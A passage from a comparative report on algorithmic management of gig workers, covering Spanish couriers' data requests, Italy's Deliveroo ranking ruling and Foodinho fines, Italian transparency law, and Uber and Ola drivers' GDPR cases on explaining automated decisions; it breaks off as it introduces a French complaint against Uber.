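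They recruited works council members and union delegates wherever possible, because representatives are better protected against dismissal. Fear of retaliation was still the main difficulty, and many initially interested workers never sent a request. Some feared that the platform would deactivate them. A late appeal on social media produced 15 volunteers from ride-hailing but only two more requests.

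Submitting the requests was also difficult. Online forms limited the length of a message or didn't accept attachments, and the ride-hailing employers had no online channel. The researchers ended up sending the requests themselves by certified post. In the main round they sent 11 to Glovo and nine to Just Eat. Glovo answered five. Just Eat answered three, but only after the researchers contacted the companies again and found that requests had gone astray. Some of the missing replies were therefore probably due to lost post rather than refusal.

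In total, 32 requests produced 10 replies, from four companies. Moove Cars and Servicar employ ride-hailing drivers.

| Company | Replies | What it said about automated decisions | What data it sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glovo | 5 | No decision with a significant effect on couriers relies on software alone, and it creates no profiles | A PDF list of orders, with the time, shop, delivery address, price and whether the courier delivered |
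| Just Eat | 3 | Its app may make automated decisions, such as choosing the orders a courier can complete fastest, under human oversight | Five spreadsheets on contracts, shifts, breaks, deliveries, logins and sanctions |
| Servicar | 1 | It uses no automated decision-making | Copies of documents such as the contract and driving licence |
| Moove Cars | 1 | Nothing specific | A spreadsheet of personal and employment details |

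The researchers found the denials hard to reconcile with a business that relies on algorithmic management. Glovo's answer depends on the word "solely". The company wrote that people intervene in its decisions and can correct the results manually. That could be true even if nobody ever corrects anything, and a courier can't see whether anyone does. Inspectors in Italy had found Glovo's company there scoring its couriers in 2022. That is a good reason to check the claim about profiles, although the Spanish operation may have worked differently.

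Servicar's letter told the worker that it creates no profiles of its "clients", which suggests that someone copied the sentence from a customer notice. The denial may still be accurate, because the platform's software assigns the rides and Servicar only employs the driver. If so, a worker could send the employer a valid request and learn nothing about how rides are assigned.

Just Eat gave the most informative answer, but it came from a privacy notice attached to every courier's contract. Couriers therefore already had the information, though many did not know it.

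None of the four companies sent an acceptance rate, a customer rating or an internal ranking, although companies in some of the other countries did. Workers distrusted these records most. Couriers told the researchers that the apps rank them by how closely they keep to estimated times and distances, and that the estimates come from Google Maps and don't account for traffic or weather. The replies contained nothing that could confirm or refute this.

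The researchers warn that the replies are too few to represent Spanish platform work as a whole. They also think that receiving several similar requests in a short time may have affected a company's willingness to cooperate. They recommend that future studies make requests through workers' representatives, because this exposes individuals less.

### What one courier's records could prove

Just Eat's spreadsheets were good enough for the researchers to compare one courier's shifts from November 2022 to July 2024 with the company's collective agreement. The longest working day was exactly nine hours, the maximum allowed. The shortest week was 20 hours, above the minimum of 16, and the total for 2023 was 1,626 hours, below the limit of 1,792.

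The agreement also requires at least 12 hours between the end of one day's work and the start of the next. Just Eat's scheduled shifts always met this rule. But the researchers found from the courier's app logins and logouts that shifts sometimes ended late or began early, leaving only 10 hours of rest. If the company had sent the schedule without the logins, they could not have detected these violations.

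Several times the courier worked 10 days in a row. This didn't breach the rule requiring two uninterrupted days off a week, because Just Eat could schedule those days at the start of one week and the end of the next. A works council that saw this pattern across the fleet might well want to renegotiate the clause.

The files also list the hourly wage in each of a courier's successive contracts. One courier's rate rose from €7.80 to €8.80 by March 2024, and the lower rate is below the €8.50 base wage set in the company's 2021 agreement. The researchers didn't test compliance with this clause, and the figures may not be comparable, for example if the agreement took effect later in some places. Still, a union could use the files to raise the discrepancy with the company.

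These checks worked because the agreement contained exact numbers and the company's files contained times to compare with them. The couriers had no such rule for how orders were allocated. Their files showed the pickup and delivery times and the distances for orders they had received, but not the orders that went to others. The researchers couldn't verify tips or overtime pay either. The test covered only one courier, so it doesn't show how often others got too little rest.

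### Just Eat's algorithm committee

Just Eat's December 2021 agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT went further than the law. Just Eat promised a committee, which was the obvious place to raise a problem with scheduling software. The company agreed to tell workers' representatives what information its algorithms use to organise work, such as contract type, contracted hours, couriers' preferred schedules and earlier days off. It also agreed to keep humans in charge of automated decisions and not to use data that could lead to discrimination, such as gender or nationality. It had to tell couriers when they were talking to a chatbot and could not use those conversations to discipline them.

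A joint committee, with two members from the company and two from the unions, was to handle all information about the algorithms. On paper, this was the best arrangement at any Spanish platform for using disclosed information to demand changes. The company would have had to answer repeated questions from the same people, who would have had time to learn the subject. But with equal numbers on each side, the unions could not have forced a change through the committee alone.

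Three years later the committee had done nothing. When Just Eat signed a second agreement on 14 January 2025, this time with the union federation FETICO as well, the parties created a "coordination committee for negotiation" to negotiate the creation and launch of the algorithm committee. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the algorithm committee did not yet exist, but elsewhere in the same work they wrote that it existed and had not begun to function.

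Just Eat employed its couriers, advertised the fact, and in late 2024 sued Glovo for €295 million, alleging that Glovo competed unfairly by not doing the same. It also wanted its agreement to serve as a model for the whole sector. It was not an obviously reluctant employer, so if the committee stalled even there, management hostility is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Unions and employers gave the researchers other reasons, including that negotiators put pay and working time first and that few of them are trained to bargain over software. The committees on algorithms provided for in other Spanish collective agreements have also developed little. In 2023 the national union and employer organisations agreed that collective bargaining should set criteria for the proper use of AI and develop companies' duties to be transparent about algorithms, but the researchers found that companies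 and unions had put little of this into their agreements.

There was also little pressure from workers. Those in the study who weren't representatives themselves seemed unaware of what the unions were doing about algorithms. They complained about tips they couldn't verify, hours that didn't match the app and orders that seemed to be assigned arbitrarily. An algorithm committee could have taken up at least the last complaint, but nobody seems to have told the workers that there was supposed to be such a committee.

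The second agreement did bring changes on more familiar subjects. It raised base pay by 1.5% for 2025, covered compensation for couriers who use their own motor vehicles and let couriers take two Sundays off each quarter. It ran until 31 December 2025.

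## Italy: information duties enforced by courts and the privacy regulator

Spanish works councils have a right to know an algorithm's rules but have gained little from that right. In Italy, three unions won a court case against a delivery platform over its ranking system in 2020, before any Italian law required employers to explain such software to unions.

### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

The Bologna branches of Filt, Filcams and Nidil, all unions in the CGIL confederation, sued Deliveroo's Italian company in December 2019. The labour court decided the case in the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an article in the journal *Labour & Law Issues*, calls it probably the first European ruling on algorithmic discrimination.

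Every Monday, Deliveroo let riders book sessions for the following week in three stages. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m., choosing from what was left. Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, told the court that riders in the first group could book as many as 40 hours a week, those in the second 13 to 17, and those in the third one or two, if any.

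Two indices covering a rider's last 14 days of work determined the rider's group. The reliability index fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The participation index rose with the rider's availability between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

A rider who went on strike during a booked session therefore scored lower on reliability, and also on participation if the strike fell on a weekend evening. Deliveroo replied that riders could protect their statistics by logging in and then refusing every order. But the app allowed riders to log in only from inside the booked zone. The judge, Chiara Zompì, pointed out that strikers would have had to travel to the zone to protect their statistics, as would a rider in bed with a fever.

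Riders could also have cancelled in advance, but that would have given Deliveroo time to find replacements, which defeats the purpose of a strike. Italian courts accept strikes without notice.

Deliveroo argued more broadly that its riders were self-employed and that the platform neither knew nor wanted to know why they missed sessions. The judge saw this indifference as the problem, because the software treated someone who skipped a session on a whim exactly like someone who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

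Deliveroo did excuse some absences. Its only witness, Martino Madelli, explained that the company corrected a rider's statistics in two situations, when an accident kept the rider from consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. Staff then used a program that simulated attendance at the missed session. Deliveroo could therefore have excused absences for strikes or illness, but decided not to.

### Winning without the formula

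The unions never saw Deliveroo's formula. They relied on its standard contract, the help pages on its website and riders' testimony, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

The evidence conflicted on whether late cancellation affected riders' statistics. Deliveroo told the court that cancelling a session, even at the last minute, had no effect. But it had warned riders on its website that cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could lower their statistics. Prisco testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Madelli at first denied any effect, then conceded that one was possible through the participation index, though he thought it infrequent.

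The court could not determine exactly how the calculation worked because Deliveroo never explained it. The judge held this against the company, the only party that could have. Italian discrimination law also helped the unions because it shifts the burden of proof to the company once there is some evidence, as Spanish law does in fundamental rights cases. In most other disputes about software, the worker has no evidence if the company keeps its formula secret.

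The unions also did not have to show that strikers had received fewer shifts, only that the rule could put them at a disadvantage. They could therefore win by showing what counted as a missed session, without any data on outcomes. The same approach would not have worked for a rider who suspected that the company had miscalculated a score or given the best orders to favourites.

Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, and told riders that their statistics would no longer affect when they could book. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but Deliveroo never admitted that the system was discriminatory. It asked the judge to close the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. She refused and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper La Repubblica. She also ordered it to pay the unions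 €50,000 in damages, but awarded nothing to riders who had lost shifts.

### The 2022 duty to inform

Legislative Decree 104/2022 gave Italian workers and unions a right to information that the Bologna unions had lacked. It added Article 1-bis to Legislative Decree 152/1997, an older law on what employers must tell new workers about their jobs. The new article covered automated decision-making and monitoring systems that provide information relevant to hiring, assigning tasks, managing or ending the working relationship, or supervising and evaluating workers. Before work began, the employer had to disclose:

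- which aspects of the job the systems affect;
- their purposes;
- their logic and how they work;
- the categories of data and main parameters used to program or train them, including how they evaluate performance;
- how the employer controls automated decisions, any procedures for correcting them, and who is responsible for quality management;
- how accurate, robust and secure the systems are, how the employer measures this, and whether those measures could have discriminatory effects.

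The Italian list goes further than the Spanish duty to disclose "parameters, rules and instructions". Its last two items would oblige a company to say who can correct a bad score and how often the system makes errors. The list doesn't include records of how the software affected the workforce.

Workers could ask for further information and access to data, directly or through a union, and the employer had to answer in writing within 30 days. Employers also had to send the information to union representatives in the workplace or, if there were none, to the local offices of the main national unions. This fallback, which the Spanish article lacks, matters a great deal in food delivery, where riders rarely have elected representatives. The Italian duty also covered businesses that commission work from non-employees, so it still applied when riders were classified as freelance collaborators.

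In 2023 CGIL unions sued Foodinho (Glovo's Italian company) and Uber Eats in the labour courts of Palermo and Turin for not giving them this information. They used a fast procedure, dating from 1970, against employers who obstruct union activity. The courts ruled that the failure to inform was anti-union conduct and ordered the companies to provide what Article 1-bis required. As in the Spanish case against Foundever, the unions did not have to show that the software had treated anybody unfairly.

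These orders directed the disclosures to unions, which know how to use them, but it is unclear what the unions received or whether they could check any of it. Uber Eats left Italy in the summer of 2023, so anything it disclosed would soon have described software that no Italian rider used. NIdiL CGIL's own report on riders, *La condizione di lavoro dei rider del food delivery* (2025), still had sections on opaque pay and on algorithmic management and sanctions.

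### How one word narrowed the duty

The broad version of Article 1-bis lasted less than nine months. On 4 May 2023 the government adopted Decree-Law 48/2023, which restricted the duty to systems that are *integralmente* (fully) automated and exempted systems protected by trade secrecy. Parliament converted the decree-law into permanent law in July.

If the duty to explain covers only fully automated systems, Foodinho could argue that it owed riders no explanation for the accounts it blocked automatically in 2022, because staff reviewed the blocks afterwards. To contest this, a rider would need to know what the staff did, which is the kind of information the disclosure was supposed to reveal. The company judges first whether the duty applies, and nobody outside it is well placed to correct that judgment.

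The duty still applies to some systems under the new wording. Deliveroo's old ranking, which calculated riders' statistics and opened the calendar to them without human involvement, would probably still count as fully automated. The new wording weakens the duty most where software scores or ranks people and a manager then acts on the result. Much of the software used in warehouses, call centres and recruitment works this way, and a manager who nearly always follows its recommendation would count as human involvement just as much as one who checks every case.

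The trade secret exemption is even blunter, because it removes the whole system from the duty when lawmakers could have let companies withhold only the secret part. Under this wording, a company with a confidential formula could refuse to say even which aspects of the job its software affects, although a competitor could not copy anything from that information. The list of six items remained in the law unchanged, but someone reading only that list would not see how easily a company could avoid the duty.

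### What inspectors found that riders had not been told

The decree-law did not change the Garante's powers, which are based on EU law. Unlike riders and unions, the Garante has the right to enter a company, examine its systems and demand answers.

The privacy regulator's first order against Foodinho, of 10 June 2021, imposed a €2.6 million fine. It also required the company to change how it processed riders' data and to check that its booking and order-assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). The Bologna unions had needed a year in court to show that one such system discriminated.

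The second investigation, which followed Sebastian Galassi's death, ended on 13 November 2024 with a €5 million fine for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. That is about €140 per rider, against less than €1.25 per employee in the Spanish fine on Amazon. One of the most serious findings, described in Centro Diritti Umani's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, was that until August 2023 the app tracked riders' positions when they were disconnected, and even when the app was closed. Foodinho said it kept location records to calculate earnings, a reason that can hardly apply to riders who are off duty.

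The investigation also found that Foodinho was sending data on riders' movements and activity to third parties it had not disclosed. Finding this took an analysis of the app's network traffic. *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*, from the digital rights network EDRi, suggests that the company had probably never done such an analysis until investigators asked. If so, no duty to inform would have revealed the transfers, because Foodinho could not have described them. Independent technicians had found the same transfers by reverse-engineering the app, and presented their work at a hackers' congress in 2023, before the regulator's order.

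The Garante banned Foodinho from processing riders' biometric data, which the company used to verify their identity by facial recognition (QuotidianoPiù, 2024). It also ordered the company to prevent improper and discriminatory use of customer ratings and to follow Italy's rules on remote monitoring of workers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). Those ratings made up a third of the excellence score in Florence, so the regulator was directly demanding a change to the score. No Spanish works council is known to have obtained such a change.

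Inspections also have drawbacks, because they are slow and depend on the regulator choosing to investigate. Inspectors from the Garante Privacy visited Deliveroo on 19 and 20 June 2019, six months before the unions sued, but the decision came only in July 2021. By then Deliveroo had dropped its ranking and lost the unions' case in Bologna. Foodinho's off-duty tracking also ended more than a year before the Garante's order.

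The second fine also suggests that the first had limited effect, since the company went on tracking riders off duty for another two years after paying €2.6 million for its treatment of their data. The order to correct one set of practices did not give riders or the regulator a continuous view of the others.

### Milan's prosecutors and the pay question

In 2026 a Milan court placed the Italian companies of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation (Simet and Bacciarelli). Such supervision generally means that a court-appointed official oversees how a company is run. The case concerned riders' earnings, and prosecutors could pursue it without a statement of the algorithm's parameters.

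It produced results quickly. Deliveroo's Italian company was to pay its workers 40% more, according to the headline of a financial news report that Simet and Bacciarelli link to. In August Deliveroo reached a first agreement with the prosecutors on pay and safety. The prosecutors in Glovo's case said that its pay rises existed only on paper and that it should hire its riders. In September a Turin court held that Glovo must pay riders for the time they spend waiting for orders. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) lists these last three developments among its related stories.

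Parliament acted on the same problem. A decree-law of 30 April 2026, published with its later amendments in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo del decreto-legge 30 aprile 2026, n. 62* (2026), created a presumption that delivery riders are employees. It targeted "digital caporalato", from the Italian word for gangmasters' illegal recruitment and exploitation of labourers. None of this is much evidence for or against disclosure, but a 40% pay rise is a bigger change for a rider than anything Italy's transparency rules had achieved by then.

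### What the 2026 decree restores

Italy adopted the Platform Work Directive on time, through Legislative Decree 208/2026, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The draft the government sent to parliament in July, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), defines automated decision-making systems as those that take *or support* decisions with a significant effect on platform workers. That closes the gap opened in 2023, at least on platforms, because the information duty now applies even when a manager is involved.

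| | Article 1-bis in 2022 | Article 1-bis since 2023 | Draft platform decree of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must inform | Employers and businesses that commission work | The same | Platforms and some intermediaries |
| Decision systems covered | Automated systems giving relevant information | Only fully automated systems | Systems that take or support significant decisions |
| Trade secrets | No general exemption | Whole system exempt | No exemption in the article on transparency |
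| Unions | Receive the information and can ask for more | The same, for the systems still covered | Receive detailed information before use, before changes and on request |

Sky TG24 notes that riders will be able to learn how much customer reviews affect their work. Under the draft, riders can also ask for a written explanation of a decision, which the platform must give within 15 days. They can take their ratings and other work data elsewhere. Every six months, larger platforms must tell the labour ministry how many people work for them and on what contracts, and must include average hours and income if the authorities ask. Workers' representatives can see these figures too. Averages may reveal low pay, but they would not show whether strikers got fewer slots than other riders.

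The decree also goes beyond disclosure by requiring a person to take any decision to suspend or close an account, and a decision taken by software is void. NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* calls this the decree's strictest constraint. Unlike the July draft, the final version lets software block an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud or unauthorised access. A mistaken block on a Friday afternoon could still keep a rider from working all weekend, when most of the best-paid work, and the points that go with it, is available.

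The value of human review will depend on how long the reviewer spends on each decision. Foodinho made about 148 blocks a day in 2022. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take roughly 25 hours of staff time a day, which three or four employees could manage. At one minute each, one person could approve them all in about two and a half hours. The draft requires platforms to employ people with the training and authority to overturn automated decisions, but riders will not be able to see whether they use that authority.

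The fines are modest. Sky TG24 reports general fines of €3,000 to €10,000, rising to as much as €60,000 when a violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns matters such as pay or dismissal. The draft set separate fines of €500 to €1,500 per rider for failing to inform riders. For a fleet the size of Foodinho's in 2022, these would total at least about €18 million. However, the draft also refers to a general Italian rule on repeated violations, which limits the fine for a single act or omission to three times the fine for the most serious violation. If inspectors treated one inadequate notice to the whole fleet as a single omission, the limit would be €4,500. The fine for failing to inform unions or authorities would be €1,000 to €5,000 per violation, with a lower maximum than on the Spanish scale. The Garante keeps its power to impose much larger fines where personal data are involved.

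The 2023 wording still applies to everyone outside platform work. The July draft added platforms to the businesses bound by Article 1-bis but kept the phrase "fully automated" and the trade secret exemption. A rider can now demand the reasons when a manager closes their account on the software's advice, but a warehouse worker whom a manager dismisses on the advice of similar software cannot use Article 1-bis to find out how it works.

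## Uber and Ola drivers' right to an explanation under EU data protection law

Italy's regulator based its fines against Glovo's company on the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. An individual driver can also use that law without a union or an inspector. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent, have spent years in the Amsterdam courts litigating how much the law requires the companies to explain.

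### Three articles and the word "solely"

Article 13 requires a company that collects people's data to tell them, without being asked, whether software makes decisions about them. Article 15 lets a driver obtain that information and a copy of the data through an access request, like those Spanish couriers sent to Glovo and Just Eat. Both articles entitle the driver to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in those decisions and to an account of their significance and likely consequences.

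Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person agrees, or if a law authorises it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. For example, if a bank's computer refuses a customer a mortgage, the customer must be able to ask an employee to reconsider (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*).

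Article 15 is unclear about which decisions a driver can ask about. It requires companies to disclose automated decisions "referred to in Article 22" and, "at least in those cases", to explain their logic. "At least" could mean that companies owe an explanation in other cases too. Austria's data protection authority read it that way in 2020, when it upheld a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later limited the right to Article 22 decisions, partly by comparing the English and French texts. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch rulings, Metikoš (2023) argues that those texts support the wider reading just as well, though he concedes that the court's reading is understandable.

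Under the narrow reading, much depends on what happens after the software produces its result. Suppose a fraud program flags a driver, the company closes the account, and the driver asks why.

| After the flag | Solely automated? | What the driver can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Software closes the account | Yes | A copy of the data and the logic of the decision |
| An employee approves the closure without examining it | Yes, but the company may deny it | The same, if a court or regulator agrees |
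| An employee investigates, hears the driver and decides | No | A copy of the data |

Under European regulators' guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review doesn't count. But to claim an explanation, the driver has to dispute the company's account of a review the driver could not observe.

A company therefore has two reasons to say that a person took part, since this avoids both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them. Glovo gave its Spanish couriers this kind of answer. The rule makes some sense when a person really does decide, because that person can give reasons. But Metikoš points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person has the last word. An employee on a fraud team, for example, only looks at drivers whom the software has already flagged as suspects.

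### The 2021 rulings

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court a month earlier, led the action, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021). The claimants were British drivers and one driver from Portugal. They were supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data.

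In two of the cases, the drivers wanted evidence for a different dispute, over whether Uber and Ola controlled them closely enough to be their employers. Software that assigns rides and rates drivers would help to prove this control. The court mostly refused to order an explanation of that software. It held that the drivers had not shown that Uber's matching of passengers with drivers affected them significantly, and it reached the same conclusion about Ola's system for assigning trips, its detection of irregularities and its "earning profile" of each driver.

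When Ola's system classified a ride as invalid, it deducted money from the driver's earnings. The court considered this significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision so that drivers could check whether the decision was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to an explanation. They had expected the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to have no practical effect.

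The court's distinction is hard to defend on economic grounds, because a deduction takes part of the fare for one ride, whereas the assignment system determines how many rides the driver gets. However, pay statements show deductions but not a gradual loss of ride offers.

According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, the court found the drivers' request for all their personal data too general but ordered Ola to provide anonymised passenger ratings and the data used for the earning profile and a "fraud probability score". The drivers could therefore see which data went into the score, but they got no explanation of how Ola used it.

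Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud brought the remaining case. Uber said that its software only signalled possible fraud and that its Operational Risk team then decided. According to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, two employees had to agree. The drivers didn't contest this account, though it is not obvious how they could have known what went on inside the risk team. Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, so the judge found that people had made the decisions and refused the drivers access to the logic involved.

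A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed by algorithm (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The order was a default judgment rather than a reversal. Uber said it had not known of the case until the week before, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Nobody had argued Uber's side, so the order is weak evidence of how the court would have judged a defence based on human review.

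### The Court of Appeal looks at the human review

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in all three cases. Uber repeated that its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the software applied dozens of rules, and internal protocols required the two employees to look beyond its output before confirming fraud.

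This time the drivers contested Uber's account of the human review, and Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. Three of the four drivers had received a message without specifics, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to drivers after a temporary block, before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. WageIndicator's *April 2023* quotes the court's conclusion that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore found that the closures were solely automated and that Uber had breached Article 22.

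The fourth driver lost. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened, because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Uber's message had also described the conduct it objected to.

The same review process counted as human in 2021 and as automated in 2023, mainly because somebody challenged it and Uber produced so little evidence. Written protocols were not enough. Outcome data showing how often reviewers cleared flagged drivers would have been much better evidence, and only Uber could supply it. If reviewers had cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged accounts, it would be hard to call their work symbolic. Uber would have to explain a figure as low as two, although an extremely accurate fraud program would produce the same result.

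A company could also restore the defence at modest cost by holding such an interview. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since a driver who can answer an accusation before losing the account is better off than one who gets a list of factors afterwards. But if the interviewer has no power to overrule the software, the interview would be only a formality. The Dutch regulator proposed guidance on this in March 2025. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade site, the draft requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted.

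### Pay, profiling and trade secrets on appeal

The appeal court also took a wider view of which decisions count as automated. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes on the two platforms that the court included: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts. These make up most of the algorithmic management on a ride-hailing app.

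For each decision, the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight given to each "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Uber had one month to comply in the data access case. A PDF was not enough where the drivers had a right to machine-readable data, which they need to load their records into another program.

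Metikoš thinks these requirements amount to a real explanation of a decision. Some scholars had argued that the GDPR promised only a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions. Others argued that the right to contest a decision is useless to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it, and the court seems to have accepted this. The word "aggregate" still leaves a gap for software that learned its own rules, because an average weight may not describe any single decision.

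Uber and Ola argued that they could withhold the information because it contained trade secrets and would help drivers evade their fraud controls. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request to protect the rights of others, but only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court found that withholding everything was neither, since the companies could disclose part of the information. According to BDK Advokati, the court also read the GDPR's own exception as limiting only the right to a copy of the data, not the right to information about automated decisions. Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the drivers' legal advisers practises, reports that the court also weighed secrecy against the harm that unexplained dismissals and penalties do to workers.

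### What Uber disclosed, and what it cost to say nothing

A judgment now entitled three drivers to know why Uber's software had flagged them. By October 2023 they were back in the District Court, arguing that Uber had not complied.

For two of the drivers, Uber had described only the human review that followed the flag, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the union's account of the ruling, reports that Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge found that Uber had given the two drivers no information about the automated part. She suggested that it might be deliberately hiding information that would reveal something about its business and revenue model. She also refused to cap the penalty, which had reached €584,000 after 146 days at €4,000 a day.

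The €584,000 penalty is a lot of money for two drivers, but Uber took in roughly that much every seven minutes in 2025, if its turnover was about €44.5 billion, as PPC Land reports. The judge thought an uncapped penalty could be a sufficient incentive, but it had not been enough in the first 146 days.

The remaining driver did receive an explanation, and the court accepted it. According to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), an automated rule used the number of his rides that ended in a cancellation for which he collected a fee, the number he completed, and the ratio between the two over a certain period. It signalled possible cancellation fee fraud because he had a disproportionate number of paid cancellations in a short time. Uber did not disclose the ratio that triggered the signal. The driver objected that without it he couldn't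 know where the line was, but the judge agreed with Uber that publishing it would make fraud just below the line "childishly easy".

Suppose the driver had 12 paid cancellations and 40 completed rides, a ratio of 0.3. He can understand the rule without an expert. If he has his own records and knows which period Uber used, he can check Uber's count, and he can argue that the passengers had good reasons to cancel. He can also infer from the flag that the limit is below 0.3, if the software worked as described. But he can't tell whether it is 0.29 or 0.05, so he can't argue that it is absurdly strict or that Uber applied a different limit to somebody else.

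Uber's argument that drivers would game the rule is stronger here than for most of what platforms keep secret. A driver who accepts rides and provokes cancellations to collect fees gets money he hasn't earned, and the exact limit would tell him how often he could do it. That is a reason to withhold the limit from drivers, but not from a judge, and it is no reason to withhold the rest of the rule from anyone.

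Uber told TechCrunch that trained staff had reviewed the accounts and that the court had confirmed this. More than two years after the first ruling, it was still unresolved whether any of the three drivers had committed fraud. The drivers had been litigating over the information they would need to start arguing that question.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The Amsterdam rulings are not binding outside the Netherlands. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, settled some of the same questions in a case about credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

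The court held on 27 February that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough because it would mean nothing to her, and a detailed description of every step would be neither concise nor easy to follow. A vague summary would also fall short because it wouldn't let her see which of her data the agency used and how. The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

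A driver could easily use an explanation of that type. But Hinns and colleagues showed that a company can select such explanations to suit itself, by mentioning only the changes it would like people to make. In the cancellation case, the explanation that the Court of Justice recommended would also reveal the limit that the Amsterdam judge had let Uber keep secret. If Uber told the driver that he would have avoided the flag with nine paid cancellations but not with ten, he could work out that the limit lies between 0.225 and 0.25.

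The ruling takes the decision about secrecy away from the company. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. National law can't rule out access to such information in advance, as an Austrian provision did. A judge in the driver's case could ask Uber for the limit, compare it with the driver's ratio and tell him whether the software had applied its own rule. This would check the outcome without telling other drivers anything useful for fraud.

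The GDPR therefore limits companies' use of trade secrecy more than Italy's 2023 employment rule does, since the Italian rule entirely exempts systems protected by trade secrecy. An Italian worker who makes a GDPR access request should not face that exemption, though the request will help only if the decision was solely automated.

How much a company can keep secret still depends heavily on which right the other side invokes. Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y derechos de propiedad intelectual*, compare five disputes, including this one and the Spanish cases about Foundever and the BOSCO program. They conclude that courts enforce algorithmic transparency unevenly because it has no legal framework of its own and relies on the law of data protection, freedom of association or access to public records. In the American case they examine, Eric Loomis had a weaker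 claim to an explanation of his six-year prison sentence than a customer in Vienna had over a €10 phone contract. Loomis challenged the sentence because the court had based it partly on a commercial risk score. The developer kept the weighting of the factors secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court found no breach of due process.

The Court of Justice has also made it harder for companies to argue that a decision isn't automated because a human makes it at the end. In December 2023 it ruled that when Schufa, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, that can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud flag that a risk team nearly always follows. But Schufa and the lender were separate companies, and the court was worried that the customer could get an explanation from neither. That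 worry may apply less to Uber, which both produces the flag and acts on it.

### An €825 million fine, six years after the complaint

While the British drivers were suing, French drivers turned to regulators. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of some 170 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had to investigate. It began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

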